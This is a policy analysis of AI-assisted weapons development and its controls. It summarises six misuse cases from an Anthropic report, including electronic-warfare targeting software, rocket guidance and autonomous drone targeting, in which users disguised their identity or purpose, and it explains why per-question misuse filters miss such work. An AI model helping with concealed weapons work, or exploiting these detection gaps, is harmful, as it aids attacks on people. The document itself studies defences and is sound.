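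Anthropic says that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated users. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence work, said of biology that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone, and he called one case "an incredibly nuanced situation", according to The Next Web.

Target data are harder to explain as part of civilian work. A phone company planning its coverage needs maps and the positions of its own masts, but it doesn't need a ranked list of another country's missile batteries. However, monitoring solvers usually won't reveal target data, because an engineer's model of an antenna contains no enemy coordinates. Such data usually appear when someone is planning how to use the equipment.

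A combination of parts can reveal more about a project's purpose than any one part. Camera tracking, flight control and radio links between aircraft all have civilian uses in drones, but a project that combines all three with a command to detonate has no civilian use. The AI agent, however, may have worked on only one part.

The customer is often the best indication of whether hardware is military or civilian, because an antenna for an airport and one for a missile battery may have the same dimensions but different buyers. However, simulation files rarely include the buyer's name, and many customers serve both markets.

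### Six cases from one company

The six conventional weapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report allow a rough test of these signals. The company chose its case studies because they were notable or novel, so they are not a sample of typical misuse. In most of the six, the users disguised their identity, their location or the purpose of the work. In the four that involved weapons development, the users already had expertise and access to the relevant hardware.

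#### Software for electronic warfare

The case closest to electromagnetic engineering involved a user in China who used Claude to build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and revise them through 12 versions. Claude wrote the underlying logic, the calculations of radar detection and jamming, the user interface and targeting instructions in Chinese. The finished suite estimated what an opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work against them. It also ranked air defence sites in the order they should be suppressed and assigned jamming flights to targets over several days.

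The suite was for planning how to use equipment, not for designing it. Its modules for calculating radio coverage and interference might have looked civilian on their own, since airports and phone companies also make these calculations, but its lists of missile sites and command posts looked military. Midway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early warning radar, missile batteries and major air bases.

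The user connected the suite to another AI model they already had running on an internal network. Anthropic does not report that anyone used the software in an operation. It believes the user is a defence researcher because account data and flagged content pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic has not published the records behind it.

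#### Intelligence on microwave weapons

Another user in China gathered public information about directed-energy weapons, particularly high-power microwave systems. The user claimed to be a defence intelligence writer who edited an internal publication and led a team of three. One of the weapons, a vehicle-mounted system for use against drone swarms, had become public only days earlier.

Over dozens of sessions, Claude helped with research, editing and briefings in Chinese for senior party, military or security officials. It also compiled a 23-page report on a foreign military's microwave programmes. The user wanted to identify the device that generated the microwaves in one weapon, and the company that supplied it, to help with reverse engineering and countermeasures. Anthropic describes the identification effort as a series of guesses with probabilities attached and does not report that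 the user confirmed the supplier.

The user already had colleagues and drew on more than a dozen open or commercial databases. Anthropic infers a state connection from the breadth of the research and the use of formal intelligence methods, but names no organisation. A defence journalist might ask many of the same questions about a newly announced weapon. The intended readers and the interest in countermeasures suggest that this user was probably not a journalist, but a filter that examined one question at a time could easily miss those details.

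#### Buying magnetometers

In the third electromagnetic case, a user in Russia wanted to buy German-made fluxgate magnetometers, which measure the strength and direction of a magnetic field. Geologists can use them to map rock, and navies to measure how a ship disturbs the Earth's field. The user, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, said the customer needed the sensors for biomedical work.

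Claude searched for intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, drafted requests for quotes and wrote tender documents. It also helped the user organise purchases of solar wafers for spacecraft, oxygen equipment for aircrews and encryption systems. The user's briefings to a director explicitly described the trade route as a way around European controls. They distinguished the case from ordinary purchasing much more clearly than the sensors did.

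The user already had customers, supplier contacts and purchasing work to do for a design bureau. One order had supposedly shipped, but Anthropic does not report that the magnetometers reached Russia. Some orders cited contracts with Russian government or defence customers. For others, Anthropic could not confirm the final customers.

#### The other three cases

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell already had rocket hardware and an open-source autopilot to build on. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic gives the cell's location but does not name an organisation.

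A user in China had Claude draft a fire control specification, parts of the software and a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system the user was already developing. The reported work consisted of documents, code and test plans. Anthropic suspects a link to a Chinese defence manufacturer but could not attribute the work to a specific one.

A group in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. The group had its own circuit boards and a collection of combat footage. It tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real boards. Anthropic thinks the group was not a state body, though it could not verify the group's claims of state funding.

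#### How far to trust the cases

All six accounts come from one company, Anthropic, and outsiders cannot read the conversations. Anthropic says it found the four development cases through internal investigations into suspected weapons work, but it does not say whether a filter, an account detail or an outside tip prompted them.

None of the cases measures uplift. In two of them, Anthropic includes diagrams under the heading "Weapons development uplift", but these only chart the stages in which the users worked with Claude.

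In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) expects more cases like the one in Yemen because AI spreads expertise. Clive Robinson, a reader, replied in the comments that second-year undergraduates could build a phone-based guidance system as a group project without AI. Robinson is probably right that a student rocket club could build a small flight computer. But the cell also wanted a ballistic missile with a range above 2,000 km, which is beyond such a club. Even on the easier parts, AI could have saved the cell time.

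### Why most flags would be wrong

Weapons requests are rare among a very large number of ordinary ones, which limits what any automatic filter can do. In an invented example, an AI company handles a million engineering sessions, 100 of which concern weapons. Its misuse classifier catches 90% of the weapons sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it flags 90 weapons sessions and 9,999 ordinary ones.

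| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, which is less than 1%. More generally, if a share $r$ of all sessions concern weapons, and the filter catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{sr}{sr + f(1-r)}.$$

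Even if the filter caught all 100 weapons sessions, still just under 1% of its flags would be right. Reducing false alarms would help far more because there are so many innocent sessions. For half of the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one innocent session in 11,000.

A flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a session concerns weapons from one in 10,000 to about one in 112. That is enough to justify a closer look, but not closing an account.

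A real filter might do much better or worse than this one. Anthropic's September report gives no error rates for its new weapons classifiers and no estimate of how many engineering sessions concern weapons. The errors would also be unevenly spread, since someone designing a weather radar might trigger the filter every week and someone designing a kitchen appliance might never trigger it.

### Sorting the flags

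#### Staged review

A company can check flagged sessions again before anyone acts on them. In the invented example, a second check might keep 90% of the correctly flagged sessions and only 2% of the others. That would leave 81 weapons sessions and about 200 innocent ones, so 29% of the remaining flags would be correct. Reading these sessions at 15 minutes each would take human reviewers about 70 hours, compared with more than 2,500 for all the original flags.

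Adding the second check raises the number of missed weapons sessions by nine, to 19. The second check also has to use different information from the first. If both react to the words "radar" and "tracking", a civilian engineer who uses those words will fail both.

Anthropic describes a staged process in one of its biology cases. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus spread more easily. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The subject alone could have been part of vaccine research, but its combination with the institute led to a full investigation. For an antenna, the same process would give reviewers a reason to look up the customer before judging the design.

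#### Account history

People who work on weapons usually need more than one session. If the 100 weapons sessions in the example came from five accounts with 20 sessions each, they would average 18 flags per account, while an innocent account with 20 sessions would average 0.2. A company that investigated only accounts with three or more flags would almost certainly find all five, but it would also investigate about 50 innocent ones. One investigation in 11 would then be justified, compared with one flag in 112.

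That calculation wrongly assumes that false alarms occur at random. The weather radar designer would soon pass the limit of three, and a longer history would only add more alarms. Reviewers therefore have to examine what the person is building, not just count alarms.

An account's history can also make a military user look civilian. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to the Russian drone group and reports that eight of them did only ordinary freelance work. A review of any one of those eight would have found nothing wrong. Keeping such records is also a real drawback for a company whose unreleased designs are in them.

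#### Institutional checks

Export law offers a model for checking customers. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, guidance from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists "red flags" that should make a seller suspicious. The product may not fit the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. The buyer may avoid questions about how they will use the product, or may want it despite not knowing how it performs.

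An exporter can generally rely on what a customer says unless there is a red flag. If there is one, the exporter has to ask questions, and if the answers don't resolve the concern, it should refuse the sale or submit the facts to the government. This approach suits solvers better than automatic blocking because it allows a customer with a good explanation to proceed. For example, a bakery would need to explain why it wants an agent to design a missile-tracking radar, while a car parts supplier asking about a short-range radar would not need to explain its request.

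BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing the end use. The guidance covers exports in general, and it isn't clear how it would apply to zero data retention, which some business customers of AI companies have for legitimate privacy reasons.

Some red flags would also apply to legitimate users. One is having little or no business background, which is true of most new companies. Another is being unfamiliar with a product's performance, which is true of any student who asks an agent to explain a solver.

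An institution's military links help show whether its work is military, but they are far from conclusive. Anthropic examined 30 days of biology-related activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. Blocking all the institutions would have stopped the worrying projects and a larger number of harmless ones.

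#### Vetted access

Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most capable biology help only through programmes for trusted users, because a classifier cannot reliably identify a person's intent in highly technical dual-use work. Classifiers would have the same difficulty with antenna design, but vetting every user is harder to justify there. Antenna design has a large civilian industry, so vetting would burden many people and prevent much less damage than in biology.

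A narrower programme would make more sense. An AI company could leave ordinary antenna, motor and circuit work open to all customers, and require vetting for requests that involve jamming, weapon guidance or the radar signature of a military vehicle. A defence engineer could then work openly, and a student designing a patch antenna would not have to apply. Someone who concealed a military purpose could still get help with a design that looked civilian, though where the military part is the same as the civilian one, that person could often buy it ready-made.

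#### Who bears the cost

| Measure | Students | Small firms | Researchers in excluded countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged review | A delay may outlast a coursework deadline | Outside reviewers may read unreleased designs | Reviewers may treat location as a further warning |
| Account history | A new account has no record in its favour | The provider has to keep records containing trade secrets | Without permitted access, they cannot build a good record |
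| Institutional checks | Independent learners have no institution to vouch for them | A short business history can look suspicious | A university's military links can count against civilian work |
| Vetted access for military topics | A thesis on radar or jamming may need a supervisor's application | Applying takes staff time that a large contractor can spare more easily | They usually cannot apply |

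A company can reduce most of these burdens for the first two groups. It could let a supervisor vouch for a whole class, set a time limit for reviews, and let people appeal to someone who understands radio engineering. Small firms could apply through a trade association or reuse checks they have already passed for a solver vendor.

Researchers in excluded countries have no such remedy, because the provider refuses them service without considering their work. Those who use the model anyway break the provider's access rules, whether they study weather radar or missile guidance. A disguised location is therefore only weak evidence of weapons work, although it is good evidence that the user broke a rule. A company that equates breaking the rules with weapons work will overestimate how many weapons engineers it has found.

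## Whether access controls hold when models and solvers are freely available

A refusal stops a weapons designer only if the designer can't get equally good help elsewhere. Critics of access controls argue that such help is easy to find, because anyone can download a free solver and an open-weight model and run both offline. In terms of uplift, a refusal reduces the share of people who produce a working design by

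$$P_1 - P_s,$$

where $P_1$ is the share who succeed with the restricted tools and $P_s$ the share who succeed with the best substitutes they can get. If the substitutes are just as good, the refusal changes nothing. If they are useless, it removes all the uplift.

Nobody has published a measurement of $P_s$ for electromagnetic design, but much evidence exists on the substitutes. Free solvers already handle ordinary antennas well, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

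### Free solvers

openEMS is a free full-wave solver that uses the time-stepping method, and its documentation lists antennas and radar among its applications. EMerge is a free finite element solver that anyone can install with one command. A list in Microwave Journal includes many more, such as Palace, another finite element program, and Puma-EM, which combines the method of moments with a fast algorithm for large objects. No vendor checks who downloads them.

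Public money supports some free solvers. NLnet, a foundation that distributes European Commission funds, awarded a grant for one. According to its grant page, *EMerge*, existing radio engineering tools are often very expensive or hard to use, and the grant is meant to help small businesses and researchers. A full commercial licence can cost tens of thousands of dollars a year. A European government that restricted free solvers would therefore be restricting software that the European Union pays for.

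Hertzon, the package used in Mair and Baumgarten's antenna trials, adds an agent connection to EMerge. It also has design assistants for radio filters, so its ready-made help isn't limited to the patch antenna. Mair and Baumgarten write that their earlier work on automated design, like the European grant, aimed to make design knowledge useful outside specialist laboratories.

Someone who loses access to a commercial solver may be able to switch to an open-source one without rebuilding the whole agent set-up. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) describes agents that operate two programs for simulating sand and soil, one commercial and one open-source. The agent uses the same five tools for both, and only a small connecting program inside each solver differs. The design suits solvers that advance in small time steps, as openEMS does, but the study did not test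 it on an electromagnetic solver.

Even the commercial products are partly available to people who aren't customers. Ansys requires a customer account for the full version of HFSS but includes the solver in a free student bundle.

### Yaoguang and the effect of bans

China's best-known domestic alternative is Yaoguang, a finite element solver from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu. Its developers released it for free in August 2024. iHLS's *Scientists Unveil Advanced Electronic Warfare Design Software* reports that Yaoguang analysed a complex antenna in 12 minutes, while HFSS needed about three hours and more than six times as much memory.

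Those figures come from the developers' own paper, and they describe the most favourable of five comparisons. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Computational Electromagnetics and Electromagnetic Industry Software*, ran both solvers on the same computer with these results:

| Test case | Yaoguang: time, peak memory | HFSS: time, peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave filter | 159 seconds, 9.7 GB | 221 seconds, 6.5 GB |
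| Connection between circuit-board layers | 51 seconds, 4.9 GB | 39 seconds, 7.4 GB |
| Radar reflection from a model aircraft carrier | 598 seconds, 75.6 GB | 907 seconds, 91.1 GB |
| Dual-band antenna | 12 minutes, 24.3 GB | 180 minutes, 159 GB |
| Array of 2,500 antennas | 18 to 25 minutes, 20.1 GB | 34 minutes, 12.1 GB |

In the dual-band case, HFSS had automatically switched to a direct method, which solves the whole matrix equation at once and needs far more memory. Its mesh was also about 50% larger. In the other four cases, HFSS was faster once and used less memory twice. The press report's claim that Yaoguang gave 50% more detail on the aircraft carrier seems to mean only that its mesh had about 50% more cells, which doesn't make the answer more accurate.

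The two solvers' results agreed closely, usually to within 1 dB in the quantities that mattered most. If the developers' figures are right, Yaoguang is a credible substitute for HFSS on problems like these, though not a better solver in general. The comparison would be more convincing if an outside laboratory had run it and checked both solvers against measurements.

Foreign bans did not create Yaoguang, whose team began its research in 2006, released its first three-dimensional program in 2007 and added antenna analysis in 2017. In April 2018 a Chinese state newspaper listed core industrial software among 35 "chokepoint" technologies that China badly needed but had not mastered. The Harbin universities lost access to MATLAB in 2020. Yaoguang then developed rapidly with funding from a national programme for large industrial software, according to Li and colleagues in Chengdu. They do not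 mention the Harbin ban, but they cite the 2018 list and later calls by Chinese leaders for self-reliance as reasons for the work.

Fear of being cut off most likely brought money and attention to a project that was already well advanced. Replacing foreign solvers also takes a long time. Eighteen years passed between the first research and the free release, and the paper acknowledges that Chinese companies, institutes and universities had mostly used foreign solvers for nearly three decades. Neither the paper nor the press report gives the number of engineers who have switched.

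A sudden ban can still disrupt a country's engineers, but the threat of one encourages the government to pay for a replacement. In this case the replacement is free, so it may also help people whom the original controls never targeted. The replacement's developers expect AI to operate the software and take over repetitive simulation work.

### What free solvers still lack

Free solvers are weakest on large problems. EMerge uses only direct methods, which can require a lot of memory, as the dual-band antenna shows. A faster version is available for recent NVIDIA graphics cards, but according to EMerge, it cannot solve large problems correctly because of a limit in another developer's code. By contrast, Yaoguang's array of 2,500 antennas had 106 million unknowns, which the solver handled by reusing the calculation for identical antennas.

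This limit matters little for one small antenna but much more for a large radar array or an antenna mounted on an aircraft. Puma-EM's fast algorithm is meant for objects of that size, but an engineer would have to learn another program and move the model into it.

Results from a free solver are also harder to validate. A commercial vendor has many customers who find errors and a staff to correct them, while EMerge has one active developer. Mair and Baumgarten could check their designs in HFSS, but someone without a commercial licence could instead compare EMerge with openEMS. The two solvers use different methods, so they are unlikely to share a fault, but a user would need the skill to tell which was right when their results differed.

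A solver also needs accurate material data, such as the properties of a particular board or magnet, which don't come with the download. *PDE-Agents* (2026) tested agents on finite element simulations, using only open models and software on local machines. After correcting their own errors, the agents completed 97.8% of the runs. Some of those runs were still physically wrong because the agent had made up material properties.

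### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Anthropic's September 2026 drone software tests also included Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 540 simulated launches per model, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 20% of the time, Kimi K3 1.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 0.7%.

Those percentages correspond to about 108, nine and four successes. Opus 5 was clearly ahead, but the difference between the other two is too small to rank them. On an easier task, releasing a weight over a stationary marker, Opus 5 succeeded on nearly every flight, Sonnet 5 on 92% and Kimi K3 on 83%. The best closed model's lead depends heavily on how hard the task is.

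The tests covered only simulated flight, not electromagnetics. Anthropic also has an interest in the policy debate, because it sells closed models and argues for limits on rivals' access to advanced chips. Its conclusion is not favorable to its own safeguards, however, since it writes that the gap "should not be mistaken for safety" and expects open-weight models to catch up.

Broader measurements put the delay at between four and seven months:

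| What the evaluators measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity, UK government tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group, which compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The last two come from the group's running list, *Open-weight models*. The British government figure is from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model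 at its release.

None of these figures is for antenna design, but Heinrichs and colleagues found that only models released since early to mid-2026 could reliably sustain a long design session. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months in this field too, the first with that ability would appear between mid-2026 and early 2027, so a refusal based on it may already be becoming less effective.

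An open-weight model may match a closed model with one solver but fall well behind with another. In *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark of older models, GPT-5 averaged a 64% success rate on simple two-dimensional finite element problems, and the open-weight model Llama averaged 66%. With a solver for deforming materials, GPT-5 scored 42% and Llama 11%.

### What an agent on a local machine can do

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026), from the University of Alberta, is the closest test to electromagnetic work. It studied agents that simulate power converters, which change one form of electrical supply into another. The main open-weight model, Flash-Next, ran on a desktop device with 128 GB of memory. The agent operated MATLAB's simulation program through MCP, and a separate script checked each result.

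| Task | Share of runs that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| Repair a faulty model | 73% |
| Carry out one step of an existing design | 75% |
| Tune a controller, with one attempt | 8% |
| Tune a controller, with simulated results after each attempt | 54% |
| Build a model from a written specification | 2% |
| The same, with twice the output limit | 49% |
| The same, with a larger model on two devices | 90% |

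The output limit is the amount of text the AI model may write before the software stops it. At the lower limit, the local agent passed only one of 48 attempts to build a simulation model. In 26 attempts, the file was identical to the empty template because the agent reached the limit before writing anything to the file. A cloud model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed all 12 of its attempts with the same limit and never used more than half of it.

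Much of that large gap disappeared when the researchers changed a setting, so a single poor score for an open-weight model is weak evidence that a determined user couldn't make it work. The local model was still less efficient, because it needed twice the allowance and even then failed about half the time.

Failed attempts make a weak model slow to produce a success even when each run is short. With one success in 48 attempts, a finished converter model took about 70 hours of running time at the lower limit, compared with 5.2 hours at the higher limit and 23 minutes for the cloud model.

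Electricity was a minor obstacle. The device's processor drew 33 to 38 watts while writing, and even the 70-hour case used only about 2.3 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a domestic oven uses in an hour or two. Waiting and checking were larger obstacles. Someone can discard 47 failures only if a reliable test identifies the one success, and a simulation with the wrong material data isn't a reliable test.

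The local agent did better in studies of whole power networks. It solved nine of 13 tasks on the first attempt and 12 on the second, while the cloud model solved all 13 once. In three of the four failed first attempts, the local agent submitted a wrong answer even though its own report contained evidence of the error. Li and colleagues in Alberta note that a supervising engineer would check for such evidence. An open-weight agent is therefore a much better substitute for a closed one if its user is already an engineer.

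Larger open-weight models need more equipment. Tunguz (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, or 11 times the memory of the Alberta device. A laboratory can buy that much memory, and others can rent servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the best models by a year or less.

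### What delay and extra cost achieve

Supporters of controls reply that refusing a user can be useful even if it delays them by only a few months. The UK institute warns that a shorter gap in cyber ability between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Refusals can also keep a user several months behind as each new model appears.

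The argument that access controls give defenders time is stronger for cybersecurity than for most electromagnetic hardware. A software company can repair a flaw in a few months, but an air force can't replace a radar that quickly. The time would be more useful against jammers and radars that change through software, since those defending against them can issue updates too. A design agent six months out of date would make little difference to a new radar in a 12-year programme.

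Controls also make weapon design harder and more expensive. Someone who can't use a cloud model has to buy or rent computers, install the software and work with a weaker agent. Getting around the controls can give investigators leads, such as an unusual purchase, a false customer name or a resold account.

Once the model and solver both run offline, the AI company can't see how they are used, so a refusal that pushes a user offline may deprive it of the early warning that supporters value. The Chinese electronic warfare user had already connected the finished software to another model on an internal network, so moving the rest of the work there might have been fairly easy. A company that finds serious weapons work has to weigh the harm of continuing to help against the information it would lose by stopping. Helping with weapons work just to watch the user would be hard to defend, which is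 one reason to share findings with authorities before closing an account.

The third reply is that hardware remains scarce. Anthropic recommends protecting democracies' lead in chips and chipmaking equipment. Protecting that lead could slow the training of the next large open-weight models and limit how many agents a rival can run at once, but it won't prevent a single engineer from designing an antenna on a workstation.

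Test facilities are a more important limit for electromagnetic equipment. Engineers measure antennas in shielded rooms whose walls absorb radio waves, using calibrated instruments that cost far more than a desktop computer. High-power equipment also needs special power supplies and safe test sites. Free solvers and open-weight models don't replace any of these. Companies that sell the instruments or rent out test rooms could apply the same customer checks as exporters, and they would see the physical device instead of a simulation file. These checks would affect complicated systems most, because a simple antenna needs much less equipment.

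### The debate over releasing open-weight models

Open weights have benefits for engineers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that users can adapt the models and collaborate more easily, and the Alberta study adds that an organisation can keep export-controlled designs on its own machines. The Semafor article also mentions that users can remove the safeguards.

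Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that openness strengthens defence because a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, calls this overstated because attackers can change tactics in a week and hospitals can't. He says developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both views and says a voluntary White House review of closed models reportedly doesn't cover open ones yet.

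Both men were discussing cyber attacks, but antennas are different because most antenna knowledge has civilian uses. A ban on releasing models that can design antennas would greatly hinder civilian work for a small gain in security. A developer could more reasonably test a model for narrow weapons abilities before release and remove training data that is useful only for weapons. It is uncertain how well removing that data would work, because a model could still do much of the same work using ordinary physics and programming.

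Shen (2026) reports in the *South China Morning Post* that researchers expect Beijing to weigh the security risks of open-weight models against their success in helping Chinese companies compete with American ones. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy, thinks China may decide that its most capable models are too dangerous to release openly as their cyber and biological risks approach those of leading American systems. Witzke is an outside analyst, and his prediction doesn't mention conventional weapons.

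If China did restrict new releases, its own military laboratories could presumably still use them. The restriction would mainly affect foreign companies, small groups and individuals, who could keep the models they had already downloaded and get others elsewhere. For example, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a large open-weight model, in July 2026 under a licence that allows almost any use.

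### Which control affects which user

A control that seriously hinders one user can merely inconvenience another. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and the earlier cases.

| User | Refusal by an AI company | Solver licensing and export controls | Limits on components and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory in a rival country | Weak, mostly a delay of months | Moderate at first, weaker as domestic solvers improve | Moderate for advanced parts, weak for test facilities it already has |
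| Defence firm | Strong if it has no approved provider | Strong | Moderate |
| Small armed group | Moderate to strong without its own engineers | Weak for simple designs | Strong for complicated equipment |
| Lone engineer | Moderate, and stronger for a novice | Weak for simple designs | Strong for anything needing costly measurements or power |

A state laboratory has staff who can correct a weaker model's mistakes and enough money to run a large model. It may also have its own solvers and years of measurements to check them against. Controls on advanced chips and components probably slow it more than any refusal by an AI company. Of the controls discussed here, only agreements between governments could apply to its domestic tools.

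A defence firm depends much more on legal access. It needs vendor support, customers who trust its results and staff who can travel and sign contracts, so it has a lot to lose from prosecution. Free software would help it explore ideas, but a government buyer may not accept a design supported only by results from a solver with one developer. Vetted access suits such firms and gives them a reason to keep records.

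The threat of losing a software licence is less of a deterrent to a small armed group. But if the group lacks engineers, it may be able to get a working design with a strong cloud model and not with a weaker local one. Refusals by cloud models are therefore more useful against such a group than against a state laboratory, at least until open-weight models improve. Export checks on parts can reinforce these refusals, because the group still has to build the equipment.

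A skilled engineer working alone can already design a simple antenna with free tools and textbooks, so a refusal mostly slows them down. A novice relies more on the agent to catch mistakes, so being restricted to a weaker agent would hinder them more. Both would struggle to build equipment that needs a large power supply or a professional test room, whichever model they used.
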